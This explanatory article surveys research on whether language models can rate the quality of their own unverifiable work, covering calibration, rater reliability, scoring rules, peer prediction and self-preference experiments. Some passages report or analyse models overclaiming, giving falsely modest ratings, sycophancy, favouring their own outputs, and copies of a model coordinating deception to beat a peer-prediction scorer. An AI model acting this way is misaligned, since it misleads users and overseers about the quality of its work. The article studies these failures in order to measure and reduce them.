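# Can AI models be calibrated about the quality of their own unverifiable work?

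## What a calibrated report on one's own work means

Language models are computer programs, trained on very large amounts of text, that write by predicting one word or piece of a word at a time. People use them for arithmetic and computer code, where a test can settle whether the output is right, but also for stories, essays, advice and research plans. Work of this second kind is unverifiable, meaning that no answer key, test or proof can settle how good it is, so somebody has to judge it. Anyone deciding whether to use, revise or discard such work would like to know whether the model can report truthfully on its quality.

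Suppose a model writes a short story, a user asks how good it is, and the model answers "8 out of 10". That rating can't be checked with a calculator, as the answer to 37 times 43 can. The product is 1,591, and over many such problems anyone could count how often the answers the model gave with 90% confidence were correct. But the story might bore one editor and delight another, and neither would be mistaken.

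The 8 is a self-rating, meaning a score that a model gives to something it produced, or a stated probability that readers will prefer it to something else. In *Self-Evaluation Is Already There* (2026), a model answers a question and then rates its answer in whole numbers from 0 to 9 on each of five attributes: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. An outside judge then scores the answer on the same attributes. A judge model is a language model that evaluates outputs in place of a human reader. It may grade a single output or choose between two, as Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) explain in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, and self-ratings come in the same two forms.

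### Calibration and discrimination

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) gives the usual definition of calibration for answers that can be right or wrong. A calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it reports 70% confidence, 90% of the time when it reports 90%, and so on. Calibration is a property of many answers taken together, so no single answer can show or refute it.

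A score out of ten is never simply right or wrong, so the definition needs a version for numbers. Call the named people or models whose judgment a self-rating should predict the target raters. A self-rating is calibrated if, for every value s that the model gives,

E[target rating | self-rating = s] = s

The E stands for the expected value, or long-run average. Across all the stories that the model rated 8, the target raters' average should be 8, and the same holds for every other rating. Resin, Yang and Gneiting (2026), in *Hierarchies of Calibration*, call this conditional mean calibration. It is weaker than auto-calibration, which requires the whole distribution of outcomes to match the forecast and is very hard to check except for yes-or-no outcomes.

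Suppose a model writes 50 stories and reports, for each of them, a 70% chance that a panel will prefer it to a reference story. The panel prefers 30 of the 50, which is 60%. The signed error is the self-rating minus the target rating, or 70 − 60 = +10 points, where a positive number means overstatement and a negative one understatement. This gap could be bad luck, since a model with a true 70% chance on each story would still win 30 or fewer about 8% of the time. With 300 wins out of 500, luck would be a very unlikely explanation.

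Overclaiming is reporting work as better or more complete than it is, whether in a score or in a statement such as "I read every source." False modesty is reporting work as worse than the model's own evidence about it supports. If a model rates a good story 4 because it cannot tell good stories from poor ones, the signed error is negative, but this is not false modesty. To establish false modesty, a researcher needs a separate indication of the evidence available to the model.

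Calibration is also not enough to make a self-rating useful. In a hypothetical set of 100 stories, half are strong and half are weak. The panel prefers 45 of the 50 strong ones to the reference story (90%) and 15 of the 50 weak ones (30%). Four models could report on these stories as follows.

| What the model reports | Strong stories | Weak stories | Average signed error | Calibrated? | Strong above weak? |
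|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The overall average, always | 60% | 60% | 0 | Yes | No |
| The true chances | 90% | 30% | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| Inflated chances | 95% | 85% | +30 | No | Yes |
| The true chances, swapped | 30% | 90% | 0 | No | No |

A model that gives every story a 60% chance of winning is perfectly calibrated if 60% of the stories win. But its scores are useless for deciding which stories to keep, because it lacks discrimination, the ability to give better work higher scores than worse work, whatever the level of the scores.

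The inflated model discriminates as well as the truthful one. A user could rely on it to choose the best of ten drafts, but it would badly mislead them about whether any draft is good enough to publish. AUROC, a common measure of discrimination, is the probability that a randomly chosen good item scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one. Adding ten points to every score does not change AUROC, which is why Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn against reading it as evidence of calibration.

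The swapped model's errors of −60 and +60 give it an average signed error of zero, even though every number it gives is wrong. Resin and colleagues show that averaging the calibration condition over all forecasts leaves only the classical requirement of unbiasedness, that the average forecast equal the average outcome. A study that reports only an average signed error has therefore tested only for unbiasedness.

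The fuller check plots the target raters' average against each level of self-rating. This plot is called a reliability diagram, and a calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (2026) traces an economists' version to Mincer and Zarnowitz (1969), who regressed outcomes on forecasts and tested whether the intercept was zero and the slope one. If the stories that a model rates 9 average 7 from the panel, and those it rates 5 average 5, the slope is one half. The model's ratings distinguish better stories from worse ones, but they are spread twice as widely as they should be. A forecaster scored with a proper scoring rule does best on average by reporting its true belief. Such a rule penalises poor calibration and poor discrimination in a single number.

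### Who stands in for the answer key

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense want developers and researchers to report calibration as routinely as accuracy. They checked the technical reports and model cards of nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All nine gave results on dozens of benchmarks, but none gave calibration, although OpenAI's older report on GPT-4 had done so. They argue that two models that are each right 90% of the time are not interchangeable if one flags its errors and the other presents them with full confidence. They propose putting a calibration score beside the main score in every results table and on every major leaderboard, and having reviewers treat its absence as a gap in method. This would take little extra work, because the standard measures need only a confidence score and a judgment of correctness for each example, and most current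 benchmarks already supply both.

This works well for tasks with right answers. But the paper acknowledges that neither confidence nor correctness has a settled definition for open-ended text. When many different answers are valid, no single text's probability can serve as the model's confidence. Labeling a free-form answer "correct" or "incorrect" also discards most of what a reader cares about. The paper suggests grouping answers by meaning as a starting point. That helps with factual questions, where good answers agree, but not with stories, because two good stories may have nothing in common.

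When a model's work can't be checked for correctness, its self-ratings can be compared with the verdicts of target raters instead, but a claim that the model is calibrated then has to specify who those raters are. Guerdan and colleagues give as possible populations the users of a system in one region, a demographic group, or a set of experts such as licensed radiologists. A self-rating that matches what fan-fiction readers think of a story may be far from what the editors of a literary magazine think of it.

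It also matters which feature of the panel's judgment the model should predict. The mean is the simplest choice and fits the formula above directly, but it doesn't show how much the panel disagrees. A mean of 6 can describe a story that everyone finds passable or one that half the panel scores 10 and the other half 2.

A model could also report the expected spread. In *Instance-level Performance Prediction for Long-form Generation Tasks*, Hsu, Braylan and colleagues (2025) ask for something close to this, a predicted score for each aspect of quality and an interval that should contain the actual score 95% of the time. They cite Huang and colleagues' point that a single confidence figure for a long text is ambiguous. "70%" may mean that the model is 70% sure the answer is entirely right, or entirely sure that the answer is 70% right. An interval removes that ambiguity, but it does not by itself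 separate a model's uncertainty about the panel's mean from its expectation that the panel will disagree.

The chance of winning a comparison is attractive because a comparison has a winner, so the ordinary tools for yes-or-no outcomes apply. But that chance depends on the opponent and on what counts as winning. Suppose each reader independently has a 70% chance of preferring the model's story. The story then has a 70% chance of winning with one reader, an 84% chance of winning a majority of five, and a 98% chance of winning a majority of twenty-five. The correct report is different in each case, even though the story and each reader's chance of preferring it are the same.

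Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, showed how misleading it can be to measure calibration against the majority verdict when people disagree. They used a dataset in which 100 people had labelled each pair of sentences by whether one follows from the other, and built an "oracle" that reports the exact share of votes for each label. Measured against the majority verdict, the oracle had a calibration error of 0.25, worse than the 0.14 of an ordinary trained classifier, because its top choice always matched the majority while its stated probabilities were below 100% wherever people disagreed. Leznik (2026), in *Soft Mean Expected Calibration Error (SMECE)*, proposes comparing the average prediction within each band of predictions with the average vote share instead of the fraction of yes verdicts. When every label is a plain yes or no, the new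 measure reduces to the old one.

If "quality" means "what these raters will say", a calibrated self-rating must reproduce the raters' errors. If the panel overrates long and polished prose, the self-rating must too, and a model that has learned the panel's weaknesses will look better than one that has learned about fiction. By this standard, a model should give its own strange story a low rating if the panel dislikes it, even if later readers admire it. The gap between quality and the panel's score is clearer for a research plan, because the plan will eventually succeed or fail, and the score is only an early guess at that outcome.

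Averaging the raters' scores can also erase differences worth keeping. Guerdan and colleagues separate three sources of variation in human ratings: real differences in how people interpret the question, lapses of attention, and the effect of making someone pick one option when several seem reasonable. A single aggregated label mixes all three. When they had five commercial models rate the toxicity of text, the usual method of checking judge models against such labels selected a model that performed 34% worse than the one their own method selected. Despite these losses, tying the self-rating to raters makes it a claim that someone can check, unlike an "8 out of 10" with no raters specified.

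### The limit set by disagreement among raters

Disagreement among raters also limits how well anything can predict their scores. The standard account comes from classical test theory, the branch of psychology that deals with measurement error. It treats each rater's score as a true score plus an independent error. The true score is the average the work would get from the whole population of raters. The reliability of a set of scores is the share of their variance that comes from true scores. For a single rater, it equals the expected correlation between two raters.

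Suppose that the scores of two experts on the same stories correlate at 0.5. Half of the variance in one expert's scores is then signal and half is error. Averaging over n experts divides the error variance by n and leaves the signal alone, which gives the Spearman–Brown formula:

ρ_n = nρ_1 / (1 + (n − 1)ρ_1)

Here ρ_1 is the reliability of one rater and ρ_n is the reliability of the mean of n raters. With ρ_1 = 0.5, the mean of four experts' ratings has a reliability of 4 × 0.5 / (1 + 3 × 0.5) = 2 / 2.5 = 0.8.

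Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, derives how well an ideal model that reports the true score of every story would correlate with the panel's mean. The covariance between the model's scores and the panel's mean equals the variance of the true scores. Dividing by the two standard deviations gives the square root of the panel's reliability, so with four experts the correlation is √0.8, or about 0.89. No predictor can be expected to do better unless it can predict the raters' errors. Uto also derives the correlation for one further human expert, √(ρ_1 × ρ_n), which here is √(0.5 × 0.8), or about 0.63.

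| Experts on the panel | Reliability of their mean | Highest expected correlation | Correlation of one further expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| 8 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.69 |

A model whose self-ratings correlate at 0.7 with the mean of four such experts has predicted their ratings better than a fifth expert would, though 0.7 may seem mediocre. Researchers can also measure the human correlation directly by correlating each rater's scores with the mean of the others, as in *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026).

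A single-rater reliability of 0.5 is realistic for some kinds of work. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) reports values from 0.49 to 0.55 for people rating models' interpretive answers. Other judgments are far noisier. In *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026), a single rating of how safe a place looked in an image had a reliability of 0.14, so the highest attainable correlation was 0.37 with one rating per image, 0.78 with ten and 0.87 with twenty. The study's predictor reached a correlation of 0.26, about 35% of the limit for the ratings collected, so noise in the ratings explains only part of its weakness.

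At the other extreme, *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (Uehara, 2026) used fluency scores that about 80 trained raters had given to recordings of English learners. A single rater's scores had a reliability of only 0.37, but the mean of 80 raters had a reliability of 0.98, which limits a scorer's correlation with that mean to about 0.99. An automatic scorer correlated with the mean at 0.82, better than 81% of the individual raters did. Rater noise in the mean explains almost none of the gap between 0.82 and a perfect correlation.

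These calculations rely on the Spearman–Brown formula, which textbooks derive by assuming that measurements are interchangeable. Editors with different tastes are not. Ellis and Sijtsma (2024), in *Proof of Reliability Convergence to 1 at Rate of Spearman–Brown Formula*, prove a weaker requirement for test questions. If the questions are sampled randomly from a large pool and their errors are uncorrelated, reliability grows as the formula predicts once the number of questions becomes large. But in their simulations of short tests that measured several things at once, the formula overestimated reliability, and a panel of three or four critics is comparable to a short test. Sometimes there is also no pool to sample from. *A standard for test reliability in group research* gives the example of parents rating their own child, where no more raters of the same kind exist. A client judging a speech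 they commissioned is in the same position.

Errors that raters share are a bigger worry. Uto notes that averaging does not remove a bias that pushes all the raters the same way, so a model reporting true scores would fall short of the calculated limit. A model with the same bias could agree more closely with the panel, or exceed the limit, without being any more accurate about the work. Small samples can also produce figures above the limit by chance. In a simulation in *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize*, the true correlation was 0.80, and estimates corrected for unreliability ranged from 0.38 to an impossible 1.72.

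Disagreement among raters limits discrimination but not calibration. The raters' errors average out among stories with the same self-rating, so the condition E[target rating | self-rating = s] = s can hold exactly however much the raters disagree. Disagreement does limit how widely a calibrated model's self-ratings can vary. By the definition of calibration, the standard deviation of the self-ratings divided by that of the panel's ratings equals the correlation between the two. If a model's self-ratings correlate with the panel's ratings at 0.4, their standard deviation should be only 0.4 times the panel's. A model that gives 3s and 10s as often as the panel does, but predicts the panel's ratings only moderately well, is miscalibrated even if its average self-rating is exactly right.

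## Theory of rewarding honest ratings without an answer key

A calibrated self-rating matches what the target raters say on average, but a model trained to earn reward will move towards such ratings only if they earn the most. For a given reward, a few lines of algebra are enough to find the rating with the highest expected reward. To predict the model's behaviour from this, we assume it is an optimiser, which always picks that rating. Trained models only approximate an optimiser, so the results give the direction in which a reward shifts a model's ratings.

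### Scores that make the true belief the best report

Suppose a model's story has a probability p of beating a reference story, and the model reports q. The Brier score is the squared gap between the report and the outcome, where a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, and lower scores are better. Its expected value is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The report q affects only the term (q − p)², which is zero when q equals the true chance p. If the true chance is 70%, the average penalty is 0.21 for reporting 70% and 0.25 for reporting 90%. If the penalty were instead the plain distance between report and outcome, its expected value would be p + q(1 − 2p). This falls as q rises whenever p is above one half, so the best report for a 70% chance would be 100%.

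The rating a model gives its story does not affect the term p(1 − p), but the story itself does. The term is 0.25 for a story with an even chance of winning and zero for one that is certain to lose. A model trained only on the accuracy of its self-ratings could therefore get the best possible score by writing stories that are certain to lose and rating them at 0%. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem for questions with right answers by adding one point for a correct answer. The expected reward for a truthful report is then p − p(1 − p) = p², which rises with p, the chance that the answer is correct.

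They prove that the same approach works for any proper scoring rule with bounded penalties. The logarithmic score's penalty is unbounded, because it is the negative logarithm of the probability the report gave to the actual outcome. Under that score, a truthfully rated story with a 60% chance of winning would earn 0.60 − 0.67 = −0.07 on average, less than the zero earned by a hopeless story rated at 0%.

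Scores out of ten work in a similar way. If the target rating has mean μ and variance σ², the expected squared error of a report r is (r − μ)² + σ², so the best report is the mean, as the definition of calibration requires. Under absolute error, the best report is the median instead. Raising the report slightly brings it closer to every possible rating above it and takes it further from every rating below it, so the expected error falls as long as more than half of the probability lies above the report.

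When a model writes the work it rates, the variance in ratings means that its reward can favour predictable work over better work. If the reward is the rating minus the squared error, a truthful report earns μ − σ² on average, where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the ratings. A divisive story with a mean of 7 and a variance of 4 then earns 3, while a bland one with a mean of 5 and a variance of 1 earns 4. Giving the error term less weight reduces this incentive but doesn't remove it.

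### How unequal penalties produce false modesty

Suppose that each point of overstatement costs k times as much as a point of understatement. Let F(r) be the probability that the rating comes in at or below r. A small increase in the report adds k units of cost with probability F(r) and saves one unit with probability 1 − F(r). The increase stops paying when

kF(r) = 1 − F(r), which gives F(r) = 1/(1 + k)

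The best report is therefore the 1/(1 + k) quantile of the ratings the model expects, which is the median when k = 1 and the 25th percentile when k = 3.

If a story's next reader is equally likely to give any of the ten ratings 4, 5, 5, 7, 7, 7, 8, 8, 8 and 9, the mean rating is 6.8 and the median is 7. The table gives the average penalty for each report.

| Report | Equal penalties | Overstating costs 3 times as much | Understating costs 3 times as much |
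|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 8.4 |
| 5 | 2.0 | **2.2** | 5.8 |
| 6 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 4.0 |
| 7 | **1.2** | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| 8 | 1.4 | 4.0 | **1.6** |
| 9 | 2.2 | 6.6 | 2.2 |

When overstating is penalized more than understating, the model reports 5 for a story that it predicts will average 6.8. The low rating doesn't come from a mistake about the story or the readers. Someone who knew the penalties could correctly read the 5 as a rating the story will probably reach, but a user who asked how good the story is would be misled. Squaring the errors before weighting them raises the best report to 6, which is still below the mean.

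If raters instead punish hesitation more than boasting, the best report rises to 8. Raters might also reward confidence directly, regardless of the work's quality. If they add a bonus of b for each point of the self-rating to a squared-error score, the best report is μ + b/2, and a penalty of b per point lowers it to μ − b/2. These shifts are the same for every report, whereas the shift from unequal penalties grows with the model's uncertainty and vanishes when the model is sure of the rating. A researcher who found that a model underrates its work could use this difference to look for the cause.

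The same reasoning covers statements such as "I read every source." If a model loses k points for making a false claim and 1 point for failing to make a true one, making the claim raises its expected score only when the probability that the claim is true exceeds k/(1 + k). For k = 3 the threshold is 75%. If the model instead loses 3 points for a missed claim and 1 for a false one, the threshold falls to 25%, and the model will often overclaim.

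### Peer prediction

So far we have assumed that the target ratings are honest, but raters can be careless, kind or afraid of giving offence. In *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004) designed a payment scheme for raters of products and papers whose quality nobody can check. They also use a small example to show why the obvious scheme, paying raters for agreeing with each other, fails.

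Suppose half of all stories are strong and half are weak. A reader likes a strong story with probability 0.85 and a weak one with probability 0.45, so 65% of all reactions are favourable. If Ann dislikes a story, Bayes' rule lowers the chance that it is strong to 0.5 × 0.15 / 0.35, or 21%, and the chance that the next reader, Ben, likes it is about 54%. If the scheme pays Ann for matching Ben, she is more likely to be paid if she says she liked the story.

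Peer prediction turns her report into a forecast. If she reports "dislike", the operator of the scheme computes the 54% on her behalf. If she reports "like", the operator computes 71%. The operator then scores that forecast against Ben's actual report with a proper scoring rule. Ann in effect chooses which forecast to submit, and the rule rewards the one that she believes. Under the logarithmic score, where higher is better, the truth earns her

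0.54 ln 0.54 + 0.46 ln 0.46 = −0.69

and the lie earns her

0.54 ln 0.71 + 0.46 ln 0.29 = −0.75

A reader who liked the story also does better by saying so, scoring −0.60 rather than −0.66. Honesty is therefore a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no reader gains by lying if the others are honest. It remains one if the operator adds a constant to the payments so that nobody loses money, or multiplies them so that careful reading is worth the effort.

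The proof assumes that raters share the operator's beliefs about how common strong stories are and how readers react to them. It also assumes that raters' reactions are independent once the quality of the story is fixed, that each reaction changes the forecast of the next, and that raters care only about their expected score. Miller and colleagues show how to adjust for known differences in taste and for risk aversion.

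Side information is harder to deal with. In Canice Prendergast's model of "yes men", an employee has an opinion of a plan and also a hunch about the boss's opinion. When the boss's report determines the employee's pay, no scoring function can extract the employee's own opinion alone.

The scheme also has dishonest equilibria. Suppose every other reader says "like" without opening the story. Ann then earns ln 0.71 = −0.34 by saying "like" and ln 0.54 = −0.62 by saying "dislike", so she says "like" too. This pays everyone more than honesty, which averages −0.63. Everyone saying "dislike" is also an equilibrium, though it pays only −0.78. Miller and colleagues suggest charging each rater the amount of another rater's payment, so that the group cannot gain by colluding. They also suggest choosing the reference raters at random after the reports are in, and sending suspicious patterns to an outside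 expert.

### The Bayesian truth serum

In the Bayesian truth serum, which the psychologist and economist Dražen Prelec proposed in 2004, raters still share beliefs about how opinions are distributed, but the operator need not know them. Each person gives an answer and also predicts what share of the group will give each answer. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, use it in this form:

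score = ln(x̄ₖ / ȳₖ) + Σⱼ x̄ⱼ ln(yⱼ / x̄ⱼ)

Here x̄ₖ is the share of the group that gave the person's answer k, and ȳₖ is the geometric mean of the group's predictions of that share. The ratio x̄ₖ / ȳₖ rewards an answer that is more common than the group predicted. The sum over all answers j compares the person's own predictions, yⱼ, with the actual shares, and is highest when the two match.

If a large crowd of readers honestly rates the same stories as before, those who like a story will predict that 71% of the crowd likes it, and those who dislike it will predict 54%.

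| | Strong story | Weak story |
|---|---|---|
| Share of readers who like it | 85% | 45% |
| Geometric mean of predictions of that share | 68% | 61% |
| Reward for answering "like" | +0.22 | −0.30 |
| Reward for answering "dislike" | −0.73 | +0.38 |

Ann, who disliked the story, puts the probability that it is weak at 79%. She expects +0.15 from answering honestly and −0.19 from lying. A reader who liked it expects +0.04 from honesty and −0.34 from lying. Each reader's own reaction is evidence about the crowd's, so each expects their view to be more common than the others predict.

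The truth serum also weakens the incentive for empty agreement. A group scores zero if everyone says "like" and predicts that everyone else will too. Mytsyk and colleagues prove that, in a large group, no shared rule for choosing answers can earn more from the answers themselves than honesty does. However, one dishonest rule earns just as much, which is for everybody to report the opposite of what they believe and predict accordingly.

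### When the raters are language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted peer prediction to free text. A separate model, called the expert, estimates the probability of one model's answer before and after the expert is given another model's answer. The second answer scores higher the more it raises the log-probability of the first. They tested this on about 37,000 questions and hid the answer keys until the analysis. They also taught an 8-billion-parameter model to deceive, then trained it on pairs of answers that the method had ranked, which restored most of the lost accuracy. The expert had only 135 million parameters, yet training on its scores worked better than training on direct ratings from a 7-billion-parameter judge.

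The method's success depended heavily on the subject. Across scientific and technical subjects, the correlation between average score and average accuracy was 0.66. It was 0.33 across other subjects, about 0.02 in the humanities, and −0.56 for general knowledge. Qiu and colleagues suspect that models hold more varied prior beliefs outside the sciences. Even the humanities questions had answer keys, so these figures don't measure how well the method would judge an essay, but they give little reason to expect it to do so well.

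Mytsyk and colleagues used the truth serum to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to adopt a user's stated view. For each true-or-false question, they sampled 64 answers from one model, treated them as if they came from 64 respondents, and used the truth serum scores as the training reward. For a 3-billion-parameter model, the share of answers that changed when the user stated an opinion fell from 23% to 4%, and accuracy under that pressure rose from 80% to 93%. Results on this test were weaker for four other small models, three of which showed no significant change.

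The experiment only partly supports the theory. Rewarding the predictions alone reduced sycophancy nearly as much as rewarding the full score did, which Mytsyk and colleagues say their analysis cannot explain. Rewarding the answers alone made the model collapse onto a single answer. Every sample then earns the same reward, so further training doesn't move the model away from that answer.

Shared training makes some of the assumptions easier to satisfy. Samples from one model share the same beliefs, which human raters seldom do. They are also independent, as the theory requires, but only once the model's tendency to answer one way or the other is fixed. The truth serum therefore elicits that tendency. If the model overrates long stories, 64 sampled ratings will all be honest and reflect the same mistake. Mytsyk and colleagues acknowledge that their reward would preserve the errors of a model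 whose beliefs were wrong.

Using different models as raters helps only if their errors differ. *The One-Word Census* (2026) measured how often each of 105 models gave an answer that no other model gave. The rate was 32% for the most unconventional model, 16% for the next, and 8% or less for each of the following thirteen. Choosing the same word is very different from making the same mistake about a story, but these models are clearly not 105 independent respondents. In *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026), groups of some small models confidently agreed on false claims after discussing them. The discussion itself may have spread those errors, so shared training need not be the whole cause.

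Agreement between different models can still be informative. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) had several models choose among twelve candidate solutions to reasoning problems. On one benchmark their consensus was right 56.7% of the time, against 36.7% for the answer that a single model reached most often. The gain came from errors the models did not share, and the errors they did share limited how far consensus could lower the error rate. But these problems had right answers, and independent mistakes on such problems tend to produce different wrong answers. Judges of a story have only a few scores to choose from, so they can easily agree for a bad reason.

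Language models also resemble Prendergast's yes men, because training on human text teaches them much about what others are likely to say. Suppose half of the stories run over 2,000 words, and the judges agree to approve exactly those. Each report then predicts the next perfectly. Once the scorer has learned the convention, rewarding mutual predictability gives an average of 0.69 per report (the natural logarithm of 2), compared with 0.015 for honest opinions in the earlier example. The theorem that honesty gives the highest reward does not apply here, because it assumes that each judge's report depends only on its own opinion. A scorer that already accounts for length would give this convention no reward, but its designers would have to anticipate every such feature.

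The judges also don't need to plan this together, since copies of one model will tend to respond to the same features in the same way. Qiu and colleagues tested coordinated dishonesty more directly, using four copies of a model as participants and instructing some of them to deceive. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, the deceptive answers outscored the honest ones when at least half of the participants were deceiving. This advantage mostly disappeared when the expert was much smaller than the participants.

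### Biases that all the raters share

Suppose that a rating is the sum of the work's quality Q, a bias B that all the raters share, and an independent error e:

Y = Q + B + e

Since only e averages out, the best self-rating under squared error is the expected value of Q + B. If a long story deserves a 6 and every rater adds 1.5 points for length, the best self-rating is 7.5. A self-rating of 6 would match the story's quality but increase the expected penalty by 1.5² = 2.25. It would also count as understatement, with a signed error of −1.5.

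A better scoring rule cannot fix this. In a second world where the story deserves 7.5 and the raters have no bias, the ratings would be the same as in the first. A scoring rule uses only reports and ratings, so it gives any given report the same score in both worlds. The same report therefore scores best in both, although the quality of the story differs by 1.5 points.

Peer prediction and the truth serum share this limitation because they also use only the raters' reports. The truth serum can sometimes reveal that a majority is wrong, if a well-informed minority answers differently and correctly predicts the majority's mistake. If every rater has the same bias, there is no such minority. Separating Q from B requires evidence from outside the group, such as judgments from people who do not share the bias or, for a research plan, the eventual result of the research.

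## Experiments in which models rank their own open-ended answers

If a model favors its own writing more than other readers do, its self-ratings will be too high for those readers. Researchers have mostly tested for this by having a model judge its own text alongside text by other models or people. The model shows self-preference if it tends to rate its own text higher. The main difficulty is telling how much of that preference the model's ability justifies, since most of these texts have no answer key.

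### Early experiments with news summaries

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and the small open model Llama 2 7B summarise news articles from two collections. Summaries in XSUM are one sentence long, and those in CNN/DailyMail are a few short highlights. Each model then compared two summaries of the same article, one of them its own, and chose the one it preferred. In a separate prompt, it was asked to identify the one it had written. GPT-4 reversed its preference 25% of the time when the order of the summaries changed, and Llama 2 did so 89% of the time, so the researchers asked every question in both orders and averaged the model's probabilities.

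GPT-4 preferred its own summaries with an average probability of 0.71 on XSUM and 0.91 on CNN/DailyMail. The figures for GPT-3.5 were 0.58 and 0.43, and Llama 2 stayed close to 0.5. Human annotators preferred GPT-4's summaries to GPT-3.5's 57% of the time and to Llama 2's 63% of the time, so GPT-4 probably wrote better summaries, but not by as much as its own choices suggest. This comparison is rough because GPT-4's figures also include comparisons with human-written summaries, which the models liked least. Better evidence comes from pairs of models judging the same summaries. Their probabilities of preferring their own work added up to more than 1, so for some articles both models must have preferred their own summary.

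GPT-4 also picked out its own summaries 73.5% of the time, while the two weaker models did little better than chance. To test whether recognising a text leads a model to prefer it, Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) some versions of GPT-3.5 to pick out their own summaries and others, as controls, on unrelated tasks. The table gives the results for versions trained and tested on CNN/DailyMail.

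| What GPT-3.5 learned to pick | Probability of recognising its own summary | Probability of preferring its own summary |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Its own summary | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| The longer summary | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| The summary with more vowels | 0.18 | 0.17 |

The effect carried over to XSUM, where recognition rose from 0.54 to 0.76 and preference from 0.58 to 0.79. Panickssery and colleagues treat this as initial evidence that recognition causes self-preference. But the versions in the last two rows learned nothing about authorship, and their answers to both questions still changed together, which suggests another explanation. The prompts were very similar and all required the answer "1" or "2", so GPT-3.5 may have learned a single rule for picking a summary and applied it to any question in that format.

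In another experiment, the researchers labelled each summary with its source and sometimes swapped the labels. On XSUM, swapping the labels lowered GPT-4's probability of preferring its own summary from 0.73 to 0.32 and GPT-3.5's from 0.61 to 0.46, so both models leaned towards the summary falsely labelled as theirs. On CNN/DailyMail, the swap only lowered GPT-4's probability from 0.94 to 0.89, and it hardly changed Llama 2's preferences on either dataset. Labels can therefore affect which summary a model prefers, but GPT-4's preference for its own CNN/DailyMail summaries came mainly from the text.

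### Separating favouritism from better writing

The simplest measure of self-preference is how often a judge picks its own answer, or how much higher it scores that answer than the others. This measure makes a model whose answers are better look biased even when it judges them accurately. A model that writes the better answer 80% of the time should choose its own answer 80% of the time.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, instead compare the judge's verdicts with a gold judgment, an outside verdict that stands in for true quality. They call the difference the DBG score:

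DBG = E[σ(δ + b) − σ(δ)]

Here δ is the true difference in quality between the judge's answer and the rival's, b is the judge's bias towards its own answer, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns a difference into a probability of winning. When b = 0, the two terms are equal and the score is zero.

In one comparison on 500 general instructions, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct preferred its own answers to those of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct 52.3% of the time. The gold judgment favoured Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time. Qwen's DBG score, the first rate minus the second, was therefore −2.2 points, which means that Qwen had, if anything, undervalued its own work. Qwen would look slightly biased towards its own answers if its judgments were compared only with those of Llama, which preferred Qwen's answers 50.0% of the time.

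DBG scores from different pairings are hard to compare because the same bias has less effect when one model writes much better than the other. With b = 0.5, the score is 12 points if the two models write equally well, but only 2 points if the judge's answers are much better (δ = 3). A judge can also get a high score because it judges badly. Among Qwen2.5 models paired with the same Llama model, the score fell from 41.7 points for the 0.5-billion-parameter version to 2.1 for the 14-billion-parameter version. Part of that fall may be due to the larger models making fewer judging mistakes. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* reports that only 51% of the examples in earlier findings remained statistically significant after a correction for judging error.

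The gold judgment came from three other models: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. In a check on 100 pairs of answers, these judges gave one model a win rate of 66%, and human annotators gave it 63%. But the judges and annotators agreed on the winner in only 74 of the 100 cases, so many of their disagreements must have cancelled out in the win rates.

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used human scores as the reference. Models and people use rating scales differently, and a judge that is generous to everyone will also be generous to itself. They therefore estimated each judge's habits and its self-preference together, with a regression that in simplified form is

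judge's score = a + β × human score + γ (if the answer is its own) + λ (if the answer is by a related model) + error

The constant a measures the judge's general leniency, and β measures how closely its scores follow human scores. Suppose a = 0, β = 0.8 and γ = 0.25. If human raters give two answers 0.5 each, the judge will give 0.40 to the other model's answer and 0.65 to its own.

Nine models answered 596 prompts and scored one another's answers on six aspects of quality, such as helpfulness and completeness. Three trained human raters also scored every answer. The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, two older Claude models showed almost no self-preference, and Llama 3 8B rated its own answers too low, especially on faithfulness to the source. GPT and Claude models also favoured answers from their own families. These effects were small, around 0.02 for the strongest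 models, but average scores mostly lay between 0.90 and 1.00, so an effect of that size could change which of two leading models ranked first.

Noise in the human scores can look like self-preference. It lowers the estimate of β, so the regression underestimates how much an answer's quality affects the judge's score. If the judge's own answers are better than average, some of that effect ends up in the estimate of γ. The raters' agreement averaged only 0.28 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, although all three gave the same score 81% of the time because most scores were high. Spiliopoulou and colleagues got similar results when they replaced the human scores with scores from models outside the judge's family. Their method also assumes that the judge and the human raters have the same tastes apart from self-preference. If the judge writes long answers and likes them more than people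 do, that taste will look like self-preference.

### One answer, eight judges

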